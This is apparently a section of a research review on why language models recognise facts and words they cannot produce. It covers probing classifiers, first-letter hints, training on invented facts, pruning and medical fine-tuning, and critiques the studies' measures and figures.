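### Which company made the Volvo B58?

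The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues give the scores of six candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B and accept both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" as correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Averaged over length | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
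| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Output probability ranks three of them correctly. It scores "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but scores "Volvo Buses" above none. After averaging over length, "Volvo" no longer scores above "BMW Group". Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" moves from last place to a tie for first with "BMW Group", above the other three wrong answers, while "Volvo" scores above two. The classifier ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

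K can be perfect even when the classifier's confidence is low. The classifier gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so it would reject all six answers if it had to accept or reject each one at that threshold. It also scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

The example shows how K works, but it is weak evidence that the model knows the fact. Both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is also in the question, so a rule that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would get a perfect K without using any information about buses. The model also did produce a correct answer when sampled. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 samples, but "Volvo" did, as its probability of 1.2% would suggest.

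### What asking the model already recovers

P(True) gave a higher K than either measure of output probability for every model and type of question. Because P(True) is a recognition test that needs no classifier, this comparison alone shows that these models rank the same answers better when judging them than when producing them.

The study's best-known result measures how much the classifier adds to a recognition test, not how far recognition exceeds recall. On average, the classifier's K was 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50) than that of P(True), which was always the best external method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so asking Llama about each answer recovered most of what the classifier could find.

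On 9% of all questions, the model never gave a correct answer, but the classifier ranked the reference answer first after the researchers added it to the list. The share was 7.2% when they counted only questions where no correct answer appeared among the 1,000 samples in any wording, the reference answer had an output probability below 1%, and K was perfect.

Luck probably explains little of this. If a question had 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first about 2% of the time. The classifier did so on 9% of all questions, which is roughly a sixth of those on which every sample was wrong. On the other five-sixths, it preferred a wrong answer.

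Gekhman and colleagues also used the classifier to choose the best of the 1,000 samples. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, the most common sample on 22.0%, and the classifier's choice on 23.7%. When they added the reference answer wherever it was missing from the samples, the classifier chose correctly on 32.0%. The gain of roughly eight points comes from questions where the model never produced the reference answer in its samples but the classifier chose it once it was added.

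The opposite failure was more common. At least one sample was correct on 44.3% of the questions, so on about 21% the model produced a right answer but the classifier chose a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses.

### Does the classifier add knowledge of its own?

The classifier is a linear probe, like the one Park and colleagues used on multiple-choice questions, so its success might likewise reflect its training rather than what the model had stored. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no test question was a training question in reverse, so the classifier could not have learned from its training whom a person in the test had married. It performed almost as well with half the training questions, which also suggests that it was not accumulating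 facts.

The classifier could still have learned general patterns, such as favouring record labels and manufacturers that are the right answer to many questions. This is less plausible for questions about marriages, where the right answer is usually different each time, and the classifier beat P(True) there too.

The classifier may also have learned to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability, but this alone could not account for the 9%. Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. The correct example was the greedy answer, and the incorrect one was sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces more unusual answers. They chose such questions so that the classifier would learn to tell answers apart rather than detect whether the model knew the topic, but this choice also made the correct example the more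 probable one in most pairs. A classifier that had learned only to favour probable answers would rank an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom of the list.

Later studies cast doubt on whether internal activations generally reveal more than a good recognition test. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in which the activations for right and wrong answers differ. Using this direction to pick answers was less accurate than the best result from a recognition test, in which the model chooses a letter, for all 36 combinations of 12 models and three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 26 percentage points. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the direction was more accurate than a score based on production, which compares the options' probabilities as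 continuations.

This seems to conflict with *Inside-Out*, where the classifier beat P(True), but the recognition tests differ. A model choosing a letter gets all the options together and can compare them, whereas with P(True) it is given one answer at a time. Some of the classifier's advantage might disappear if the model could compare its candidate answers side by side. The wrong answers in *Inside-Out* were also probably harder to reject, because they came from the model itself.

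Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a badly placed threshold can make knowledge look hidden. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "yes" every time. A classifier using the model's activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. "Yes" had the higher score in every case, but moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage in ranking shrank to less than one percentage point.

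Such a threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that accepts nearly everything can still have a high K under P(True). The Volvo table shows this, with four of the six answers scoring above 0.9. A different result from Villuri and colleagues is a bigger problem for the paper. When models generated answers freely, ten visible features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as a classifier on the activations. K compares answers to the same question, which removes the influence of the question's difficulty but not of the answers' form. The most useful control missing from *Inside-Out* is a test of how well a classifier ranks the same answers from their text alone.

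Another way to test whose knowledge a classifier uses is to give it a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. On factual questions, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models. This may be because the models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, statistically significant in all nine comparisons. They gave no such advantage in mathematics. Activations therefore seem to carry some information about a model's own memory for facts, but much of what these classifiers use is also available from other models. When a model doesn't know a fact, predicting whether it will answer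 correctly is also easier than ranking answers, because its activations can still indicate that the question is obscure.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also reports mixed results. Adding activations to a combination of several output signals improved the prediction of errors in multiple-choice answers, but helped little on another task. Given these studies, the firmer result of *Inside-Out* is the advantage of P(True) over output probability. The further gain from the classifier probably does not come entirely from the classifier's own knowledge, since the training questions could not supply the test answers, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

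### Recognising a word but failing to name it

The second large study needs no access to a model's activations. Xia and colleagues took 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions from dictionaries, mostly of nouns. They left out proper names and definitions that contained a form of the word, and reworded the rest so that models could not simply complete a memorised entry. They tested six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

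The models failed to name 15 to 29% of the English words in any of 21 attempts, and 57 to 72% of the Chinese words, which were harder by design. The recognition test then offered the right word alongside a similarly spelled word where there was one, a word with an overlapping definition, and a random word of similar length and frequency. Under the three-out-of-four rule described earlier, the models recognised 1,779 of the English words they had failed to name and did not recognise 159, a ratio of 11.2 to 1. In Chinese the counts were 2,689 and 551, or 4.9 to 1. These counts pool all six models, so the same word can be counted up to six times.

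Guessing could produce more passes than the 5% expected from independent guesses, because models do not guess afresh for each order. On 96% of the English failures, they chose the same word at least three times out of four. The researchers estimate that a model that blindly settled on one word would pass 24.0% of the time in English and 23.3% in Chinese. The actual pass rates were 88.7% and 78.4%, so guessing explains only a small part of the result.

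### Replacing the right word with a plausible wrong one

A model could also pass by choosing the word that fits the definition best, without having connected the two before. To see how often this happens, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with the wrong word that fitted the definition most closely, keeping the other three options. Four models consistently chose this decoy for 28 to 41% of the definitions. When the right word was included, they chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

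A reasonable fit is therefore enough to pass in about a third of cases. Suppose that 35% of the words a model does not recognise pass the test this way, and that the test counts ten recognised words for every unrecognised one. That one word is only 65% of the true unrecognised count, which is 1/0.65, or about 1.54. The extra 0.54 was wrongly counted as recognised, so the recognised count falls from 10 to 9.46 and the corrected ratio is about 6 to 1. Using each model's own decoy rate, the researchers get 6.0 to 1 in English and 2.7 to 1 in Chinese, down from 10.0 and 4.3 for the same four models.

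Even this correction may be too small. The decoy usually fits less well than the right answer, so a model that chose only by fit would pick the right answer more often than the decoy.

Harder recognition tests lowered the ratio. When all three distractors were the words whose definitions overlapped most with the definition shown, the ratio for the six models fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. When the model also had to define the word correctly on seeing it, the two changes together lowered the ratio for four models from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese.

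These lower ratios still count a word as unrecognised only if the model fails the harder multiple-choice test. They leave out words for which the model passes that test but cannot give a definition. If those words and all unclear cases count as unrecognised, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words falls to 1.7 to 1 in English and 0.65 to 1 in Chinese. This scoring is probably too harsh, because the definition test makes mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B passed it for only 78% of the Chinese words that it could name. Models recognise most of the English words they cannot name under every version of the test, but whether they do so in Chinese depends on the scoring.

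### Giving the first letter

Because a four-option test always supplies the word, Xia and colleagues put more weight on a test that supplies only its beginning. In one case, which they describe as unusually clean, Qwen2.5-72B had to name the belief that a country should conduct its foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but in the recognition test it chose the right word, "unilateralism", in all four orderings of the options. When told that the word began with *u*, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 samples. It never did so in 20 new samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

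The table shows how often, across all the failures, the right word appeared at least once. For Chinese, the hint was the first character, which is usually a larger part of the word than a single letter is in English.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Tried again without a hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Given the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Given a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

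All of these words started with a score of zero, and some were bound to appear in any new set of samples, so the hint has to be compared with a second attempt without it. The hint added about 50 percentage points to the second attempt's result in English and 30 in Chinese, with gains in every model and both languages.

Recognition predicts only moderately well which words a model will produce after a hint. Given the correct letter, models recovered 62.8% of the English words they had recognised and 49.1% of those they had not, which the earlier table counts as "neither recognised nor produced". In Chinese the figures were 36.4% and 24.7%. Failing both tests therefore does not prove that a model lacks a word, and the table's cells seem to divide a graded scale.

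The gain from the letter hint does not seem to come from showing which of several correct words the tester wants. Three people checked 640 of the English definitions and confirmed only 330 as pointing to a single word, but the hint added 50.5 percentage points for those 330 and 50.1 for the rest.

### Retrieving a word or searching for one that fits

The first letter may help the model retrieve a word it already associates with the definition, or the model may search its stored words for one that begins with that letter and fits the definition.

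The letter could help a great deal just by ruling out other answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "isolationism" a probability of 98%, "unilateralism" 0.5%, and all other words beginning with *u* 0.1% together. It has a 90% chance of never producing "unilateralism" in 20 samples. If the hint only excludes words with other initials, the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, because the stronger rival is gone, just as leaving Sydney off the list helped Canberra. A wrong letter would exclude the right word, which is consistent with the table, where wrong-letter hints score below the second attempt. On this account, the model already gave "unilateralism" a higher probability than the other *u*-words, and the hint made this visible in its answers.

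Xia and colleagues tried several hints to narrow down the explanation. When they gave the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. The models were therefore not just putting letters together to make a plausible answer. But the prompt asked for a real word, so a search through stored words would give the same result.

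Giving the first letter of the right word produced that word on 53 to 73% of the English items, while giving the first letter of a decoy, a real word that fitted the definition less well, produced the decoy on 14 to 21% of the same items. Both accounts also predict this difference, because the right word fits the definition better.

A comparison between equally good fits is more informative. If models chose only by fit and first letter, a decoy that fitted as well as the right word should appear about as often. In English, the right word appeared 61.8% of the time and the decoy 32.9%. This is some evidence for an existing link between the definition and the word, but it comes from only 44 definitions, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 percentage points. The right word might also be more common in the training text, or appear more often near words from the definition,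 and either could help a search too. In Chinese, there was practically no difference (32.0% and 30.8%).

If the letter worked purely as a filter, rare initials should help more than common ones because they exclude more words. The hint recovered 65% of the English words with the rarest initials and 56% of those with the most common, but this difference is too uncertain to show whether the letter works this way. The test is also indirect because it uses how many dictionary words start with each letter, while a filter's effect depends on how many of those words fit the definition.

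Looking inside a model before it receives the hint could separate the accounts. Cárdenas Piepereit's *Before the Word* (2026) took a step in this direction with three small models and 200 nouns. After a model read a description that omitted the noun, its activations resembled those for the right noun more than those for comparable nouns. Copying these activations into a prompt with no useful description made the right noun more probable. But the clearest effect came from copying the activations for the whole description, which is close to giving the model the description itself. Copying the activations at a single position, taken from halfway through the model's layers, had only a weak effect.

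For objects the models failed to name, Cárdenas Piepereit measured only whether two descriptions of the same object led to similar activations, and the results were mixed across the models. So the study also doesn't show that the noun was present in those cases.

Both accounts require some knowledge of the word, since even a search can only find a word that the model has stored and can recognize as fitting the definition. But a successful search would not show that the model had connected the word with that definition before the hint. Similarly, someone who solves a crossword clue after filling in the first letter plainly knows the word, though the clue alone may never have called it to mind.

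### From words to facts

Xia and colleagues ran the same procedure in English on 300 items that did not ask for a word's definition: 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 multiplications of two-digit numbers. Across four models, the correct hint recovered only 6 of the 303 answers (2.0%) that models had recognised but not produced, compared with about 63% of such answers for English words. A wrong hint recovered 4 of the 303.

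The cue results therefore cannot be applied to facts in general. But the 2.0% is weak evidence that hints fail with ordinary facts. Each model failed on between 96 and 101 of the 300 items, close to the number of multiplications, and Xia and colleagues report that their recognition test classified arithmetic as recognised but not produced. If most of the failures were multiplications, the result is little evidence about names and places, because a model has to calculate a product, and knowing how it begins does not supply the rest. The researchers also controlled the hints and distractors less carefully for these items than for words.

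*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests hints on factual questions more directly. It gives a model either the first token of the right answer or a wrong first token that fits the same type of question and was about equally probable before the hint. For an Olympic host city, these might be the beginnings of "Paris" and "London". Models changed their original answer on most questions, about as often after a wrong token as after a right one, so a changed answer indicates uncertainty rather than recognition of the hint. But models continued from the right token with more confidence, which suggests that they had some information about the answer beyond its type and initial probability.

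The model's greater confidence after a correct start supports the idea that a partial cue can help retrieve stored facts as well as words. It does not reproduce the result for words, where the whole answer was produced after repeated failure. The cue also has to come from someone who already knows the answer's first token. Without that help, the model would have to choose the correct first token over the one it already prefers.

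## How training, fine-tuning and compression open the gap

Researchers rarely know how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data, so they can measure the gap between recognition and recall but cannot trace how it develops. To avoid this problem, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts in *The Future of Facts*. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them, and they retained the ability to confirm them better when training moved on to other material. Other researchers have deleted some of a trained model's weights or trained it further on a narrow subject, and found that open answers get worse by more than multiple-choice scores do. Part of that decline is in how the models word their answers rather than in what they remember.

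### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The facts cover six areas, including medicine and politics, with 25 facts in each, and each fact appears in ten differently worded sentences. Fine-tuning here meant continuing the training of finished chatbots on this small set of text. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

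The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers tested recall by asking what cures the disease, and recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali cures it. They asked each yes-or-no question in two ways, once asking whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would be right only half the time.

In every model, recognition improved first, so for a while the models could confirm facts that they could hardly ever state. The gap then narrowed as both scores approached their maximum, sooner in the larger models, although the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap to the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would miss the gap. Davidson and colleagues think Yuda Song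 and colleagues found no gap when they tested Qwen-2 on Natural Questions because the model may have seen those facts often enough for recall to catch up.

Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. Recognition levelled off even higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts.

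In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote all the sentences about a fact to give a new answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but they confirmed both the old and new answers when asked about each. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that nothing in the new sentences said the old answer was wrong. A model can therefore pass a recognition test on an outdated answer. For some of the invented facts, though, accepting both answers is reasonable, since a disease can have two cures.

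The wrong statements in these experiments were easy to reject because they paired an invented answer with something real, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because nobody can be sure that an invented drug does not cure an invented disease. But a model could reject the malaria statement using what it knows about malaria, and accept the right statement merely because it had seen both invented names in training. Offering a different invented drug for Blue Striped Axzazari would have better tested whether the model had learned the pairing. Familiarity with the names may therefore explain some of recognition's head start.

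### Discounting a model that always says yes

Davidson and colleagues also propose a measure of how useful a model's verdicts are to someone who brings it an answer to check. Let *a* be the probability that the proposed answer is wrong, A the probability that the model accepts a right answer, and R the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The share of correct verdicts is

V = (1 − a) × A + a × R

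A model that always said yes would score 1 − a, and one that always said no would score a. The measure subtracts whichever of these is higher:

V′ = V − max(a, 1 − a)

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, V is 0.84 and V′ is 0.34. If a tenth are wrong, V is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.81, and V′ is −0.09. In that case, a user would be right more often by assuming every proposed score is correct than by asking the model.

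V′ can never exceed the smaller of a and 1 − a, which is at most 0.5, while a recall score can reach 1, so the two are not directly comparable. Davidson and colleagues report the generation-verification gap in commercial models as V minus the recall score, without the correction. By that method, a model that recalled nothing and guessed every verdict would have a gap of 50 percentage points.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery draws

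Outsiders cannot control what commercial models learn, so Davidson and colleagues chose facts that people write about to different degrees. They used closing values of the S&P 500 share index (widely reported), NBA basketball scores (less so), and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers (hardly at all). The events ran from 2002 to 2024. The web grew enormously over that period, so recent events should appear in more of the training text. To create the wrong candidates, they changed index values by up to 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

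For the oldest events, the models could often neither state nor verify the facts. For later events they could verify the facts but not state them, and for the most recent they could do both. They reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for the lottery. The order matches the experiments with invented facts, although the researchers inferred rather than measured how much text the models had seen.

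The table shows average scores across the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts after the standard correction for guessing.

| Model | Recall | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Correct verdicts | After the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
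| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | −22% |

Before the correction, the first five models score 18 to 33 points higher on recognition than on recall. Afterwards, their two scores are within 4 points of each other, so on average these results give little sign that the models recognise facts they cannot produce. The gap varies by period, however. For the basketball games from around 2013, it is still 18 points after the correction, with recognition at 68% and recall at 50%.

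Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. The uncorrected figures support this, with the gap rising from 28 to 39 points in the GPT family and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini family. But as any model gets worse, its recall falls towards zero while the accuracy of its verdicts falls only towards 50%, and this alone widens the uncorrected gap. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, even though its verdicts were right less than half the time.

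The bias towards affirming is a more convincing result. GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of right answers but also 36% of wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues measure the bias as the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 18 points for GPT 5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no such bias, but smaller models in the same family had biases of 14 and 22 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning suggests how a model can judge a statement about a fact it does not remember. Asked about a lottery draw from August 2002, it reasoned that statements in prompts of this kind are often accurate, and accepted the numbers. Another time, it concluded that the numbers were probably made up as a test, and rejected them. It gave no sign of remembering the draw in either case.

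Researchers tested models on outdated answers using the Billboard Hot 100, which changes every week. They asked whether a certain song had held a certain position in a given week. The wrong songs were either random ones from the top ten or songs that had held the same position one to five weeks earlier or later. For GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of correctly rejecting a wrong song were about 40% lower when it came from a nearby week than when it was random. A model that rejected random songs 80% of the time, for example, would reject songs from nearby weeks about 71% of the time.

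A model with a vague memory of dates would also make these mistakes, which Davidson and colleagues see as a trace of the multi-verse state. Gemini 3 Flash confused the correct song with songs from later weeks about as often as with songs from earlier ones, and a song that has not yet reached a position cannot be an outdated answer. GPT 5.4's errors more often involved songs from earlier weeks, which fits outdated answers better.

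### Alice and Bob disagree about a score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the practical difference between the two tests with an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it answers correctly 50% of the time. If they instead ask it to check each of their scores separately, it accepts a right score 80% of the time and rejects a wrong one 88% of the time. Together, the two checks have four possible results.

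| Verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Accepts neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which is unlikely for two questions about one game. If the model remembers the game, it should get both verdicts right, and if it tends to agree with whatever people propose, it will accept both scores. But the conclusion hardly depends on this assumption. The model accepts Alice's score 80% of the time and Bob's 12%, so however the verdicts are related, it must accept Alice's score and reject Bob's between 68% and 80% of the time. Her lead over Bob is always 68 points.

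A wrong answer to the open question would usually be a third score that supports neither person, so the 50% is not quite the coin flip that Davidson and colleagues liken it to. Alice would therefore win nearly every dispute that the open answer settled. Checking both scores helps her by settling more disputes in her favour, about 70% instead of 50%. That advantage depends on Bob's error resembling the random changes in the test. A score he remembered from another game between the same teams might be harder to reject.

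### Why more reasoning effort did not help

Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left recall almost unchanged in all six models. GPT 5.4 stayed at 45%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65% to 64%. In the GPT models, the extra effort mainly increased the tendency to accept answers, whether right or wrong. GPT 5.4 mini went from accepting 71% of right answers to accepting 91%, but from rejecting 54% of wrong ones to rejecting only 43%.

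This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that models have encoded but do not otherwise know. But they compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues compared two amounts of thinking. The first stretch of thinking may bring most of the benefit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning at higher effort, with almost no change in accuracy. Two Gemini 2.5 models did gain more than 6% on SimpleQA, but only when their reasoning limit rose from 256 tokens to 1,024. The lower limit had often cut their reasoning short.

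The facts also differ. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps recall largely because the model first writes down related facts, such as the earlier kings of Nepal. Knowing other lottery draws doesn't help a model recall the numbers of a given draw, and knowing other games helps little with a final score. Testing the same scores and draws with thinking switched off would show how much of the disagreement comes from the facts and how much from the settings.

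### Lost, demoted or badly expressed

When a model's answer to a question stops being marked correct after further training or compression, the model may have lost the correct answer, may now rank another answer above it, or may phrase it in a way the grader rejects.

| The answer is | What has happened | How a tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | The model no longer has enough information to prefer the right answer | It fails even with options, hints or many samples |
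| Demoted | The model still ranks the right answer highly, but ranks another above it | It gives the answer in some samples, or picks it when the options leave out the stronger rival |
| Badly expressed | The reply contains the right answer in a form that the grader rejects | A person or a more flexible grader accepts the reply |

A model can recognise an answer but fail to produce it because it ranks another answer higher. Counting a badly expressed answer as a recall failure overstates the gap between recognition and recall, because the model did produce the answer.

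In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show how training can demote many answers at once. They trained a small model on biographies of two groups of invented people. Each group's home towns, employers and other details came from a separate list. They then trained the model on new people whose details came from the second group's list. Recall of the first group collapsed. It partly returned as training on the new people continued, although the model never saw the first group again, and then slowly declined.

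This happens because training on the new facts shifts the model's scores for all old facts in the same direction. In an invented example, the model's scores for someone's home town are 8 for Manchester (the correct answer), 5 for Leeds and 3 for Boston, and only Boston is on the second list. Training adds 6 to every town on that list, so Boston rises to 9 and becomes the model's answer. The model would then fail a recall test, but it would pass a multiple-choice test with options from the first list because Manchester still scores higher than Leeds.

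To check this, Palit and colleagues split the change in each old fact's scores into the average change for facts of the same type and a remainder specific to that fact. Subtracting the average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared change had therefore hidden the answers, while the changes specific to each fact were gradually erasing them. Once the model had learned the new facts, the shared change made them harder to tell apart, so further training partly reversed that change.

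They found a similar pattern in an ordinary language model, OLMo 2 1B, when they trained it on new facts about invented people. Training it on the manufacturers of real products also lowered its recall of old facts, and this time recall did not recover by itself. But removing the largest single component of the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost answers, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The same process might explain part of the fast collapse in recall that Davidson and colleagues saw, but nobody has tested this on their models.

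### Deleting half of the weights

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. One method, pruning, sets the weights that seem least important to zero. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prunes half of the weights of Qwen3-8B in its main experiment and tests the model on 200 questions in each of nine languages. The open questions come with the source passage, so the model can look for the answer there. The results are therefore better evidence of how pruning affects a model's ability to produce an answer than of how it affects memory.

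Wen and colleagues took the questions that the model had answered correctly in both open and multiple-choice form before pruning. After pruning, the model could still recognise the answer to 12% of these questions in English but could no longer produce it. The share was much higher in some other languages. The last two columns below show how many percentage points the accuracy of open answers fell after pruning, first with no example in the prompt and then with one example question and answer.

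| Language | Recognised but no longer produced | Accuracy lost, no example | Accuracy lost, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

Wen and colleagues argue that pruning mostly lowers the rank of right answers rather than erasing them. On questions where the pruned model could recognise the right answer but no longer produce it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among possible next tokens, compared with 17 on questions that the original model had already failed. Pruning lowered the accuracy of greedy decoding from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

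However, drawing ten samples recovered the right answer for only 30% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong under greedy decoding. The figure was 59% in Swahili but 12% in Bengali, which had the most answers that the model recognised but no longer produced. A worked example also helped least in Bengali, so demotion is a weaker explanation there.

The recognition test was also easy because its distractors were answers to other questions, so the right option was probably often the only one that appeared in the passage. A model could then choose it by matching words. Wen and colleagues tried distractors with similar spelling, which made little difference, but these were also answers to other questions.

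The paper's opening example is probably a badly expressed answer rather than a demoted one. Asked when people discovered the Azores, the original model replied "Around 1427" and the pruned model replied "the 15th century". The second reply is less precise but consistent with the first. The grader marked it wrong because it lacked the reference answer's wording.

In smaller Qwen3 models, by contrast, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open accuracy, which suggests that pruning had destroyed information they needed even to recognise the answer. The versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters lost at most 2% of their multiple-choice accuracy, perhaps because larger models store the same information in more places. But size cannot be the whole explanation. After pruning, Phi-3-mini, another small model, could still recognise but no longer produce the answers to 49.6% of the questions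 it had previously answered correctly in both forms.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, compared more kinds of damage. They applied seven, including pruning and random noise, to eight models and gave them 16 tasks, among them naming capital cities without a passage to read. They describe the share of a model's original ability that survives, after correcting for chance, as

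c = exp(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given answer format. When they counted any reply that contained the right answer, n was typically 1.45 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing one. If damage leaves 90% of a model's ability to choose, it should leave about 86% of its ability to write the answer (0.9^1.45). If it leaves 50% of the first, it should leave about 37% of the second.

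This difference is smaller than the results of Wen and colleagues might suggest, and it depends on the correction for chance. Some of the written tasks also listed options, so models could guess those answers too. When Wang and Bagci stopped correcting the written answers for lucky guesses, choosing was more robust in only five of the eight models, fewer than the seven they had said in advance they would require.

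The damaged models lost rare answers first. Among capitals that a model had known before the damage, how often the country and its capital appeared together in a large collection of text predicted which ones the model still knew. This conflicts with *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu and Semenova, 2026), which reports that compression removes a larger share of well-known facts than of obscure ones. Wang and Bagci attribute such results to grouping facts by the popularity of the subject instead of the answer, and to including facts that the model never knew. In their own data, the capital's frequency mattered among equally common countries, but the country's frequency made no difference once capitals were equally common.

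They also found many badly expressed answers. When they asked damaged models to write the answer twice, separated by a comma, 83% of the errors at moderate damage broke this format. In 69% of all failures on this task, the same model gave the right answer when asked to write it once.

### Medical training and long-winded answers

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can lower its scores on others, and researchers often treat this as forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for example, measures how well a model has kept the facts it already knew by its accuracy on them. Chen, Wang and colleagues ask whether the facts are really gone in *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four-option medical exam questions, then tested it on general knowledge.

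The model's score on the open questions of TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on the non-medical multiple-choice questions of MMLU rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%. Because these benchmarks cover different facts, Chen and colleagues also asked a set of TriviaQA questions in both open and multiple-choice form. Open accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The researchers call the problem "factual access failure" and describe the facts as stored but inaccessible.

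Their own inspection of the errors points to a simpler cause, the format or length of the replies. This was the problem in 77.3% of the 300 replies they read, all to questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training but not after it. The scores above use exact match, which requires the whole reply to equal an accepted answer apart from minor differences such as capital letters. One reply began correctly but then ran on into an explanation. The medical training would encourage this, because its example answers gave the correct option followed by an explanation.

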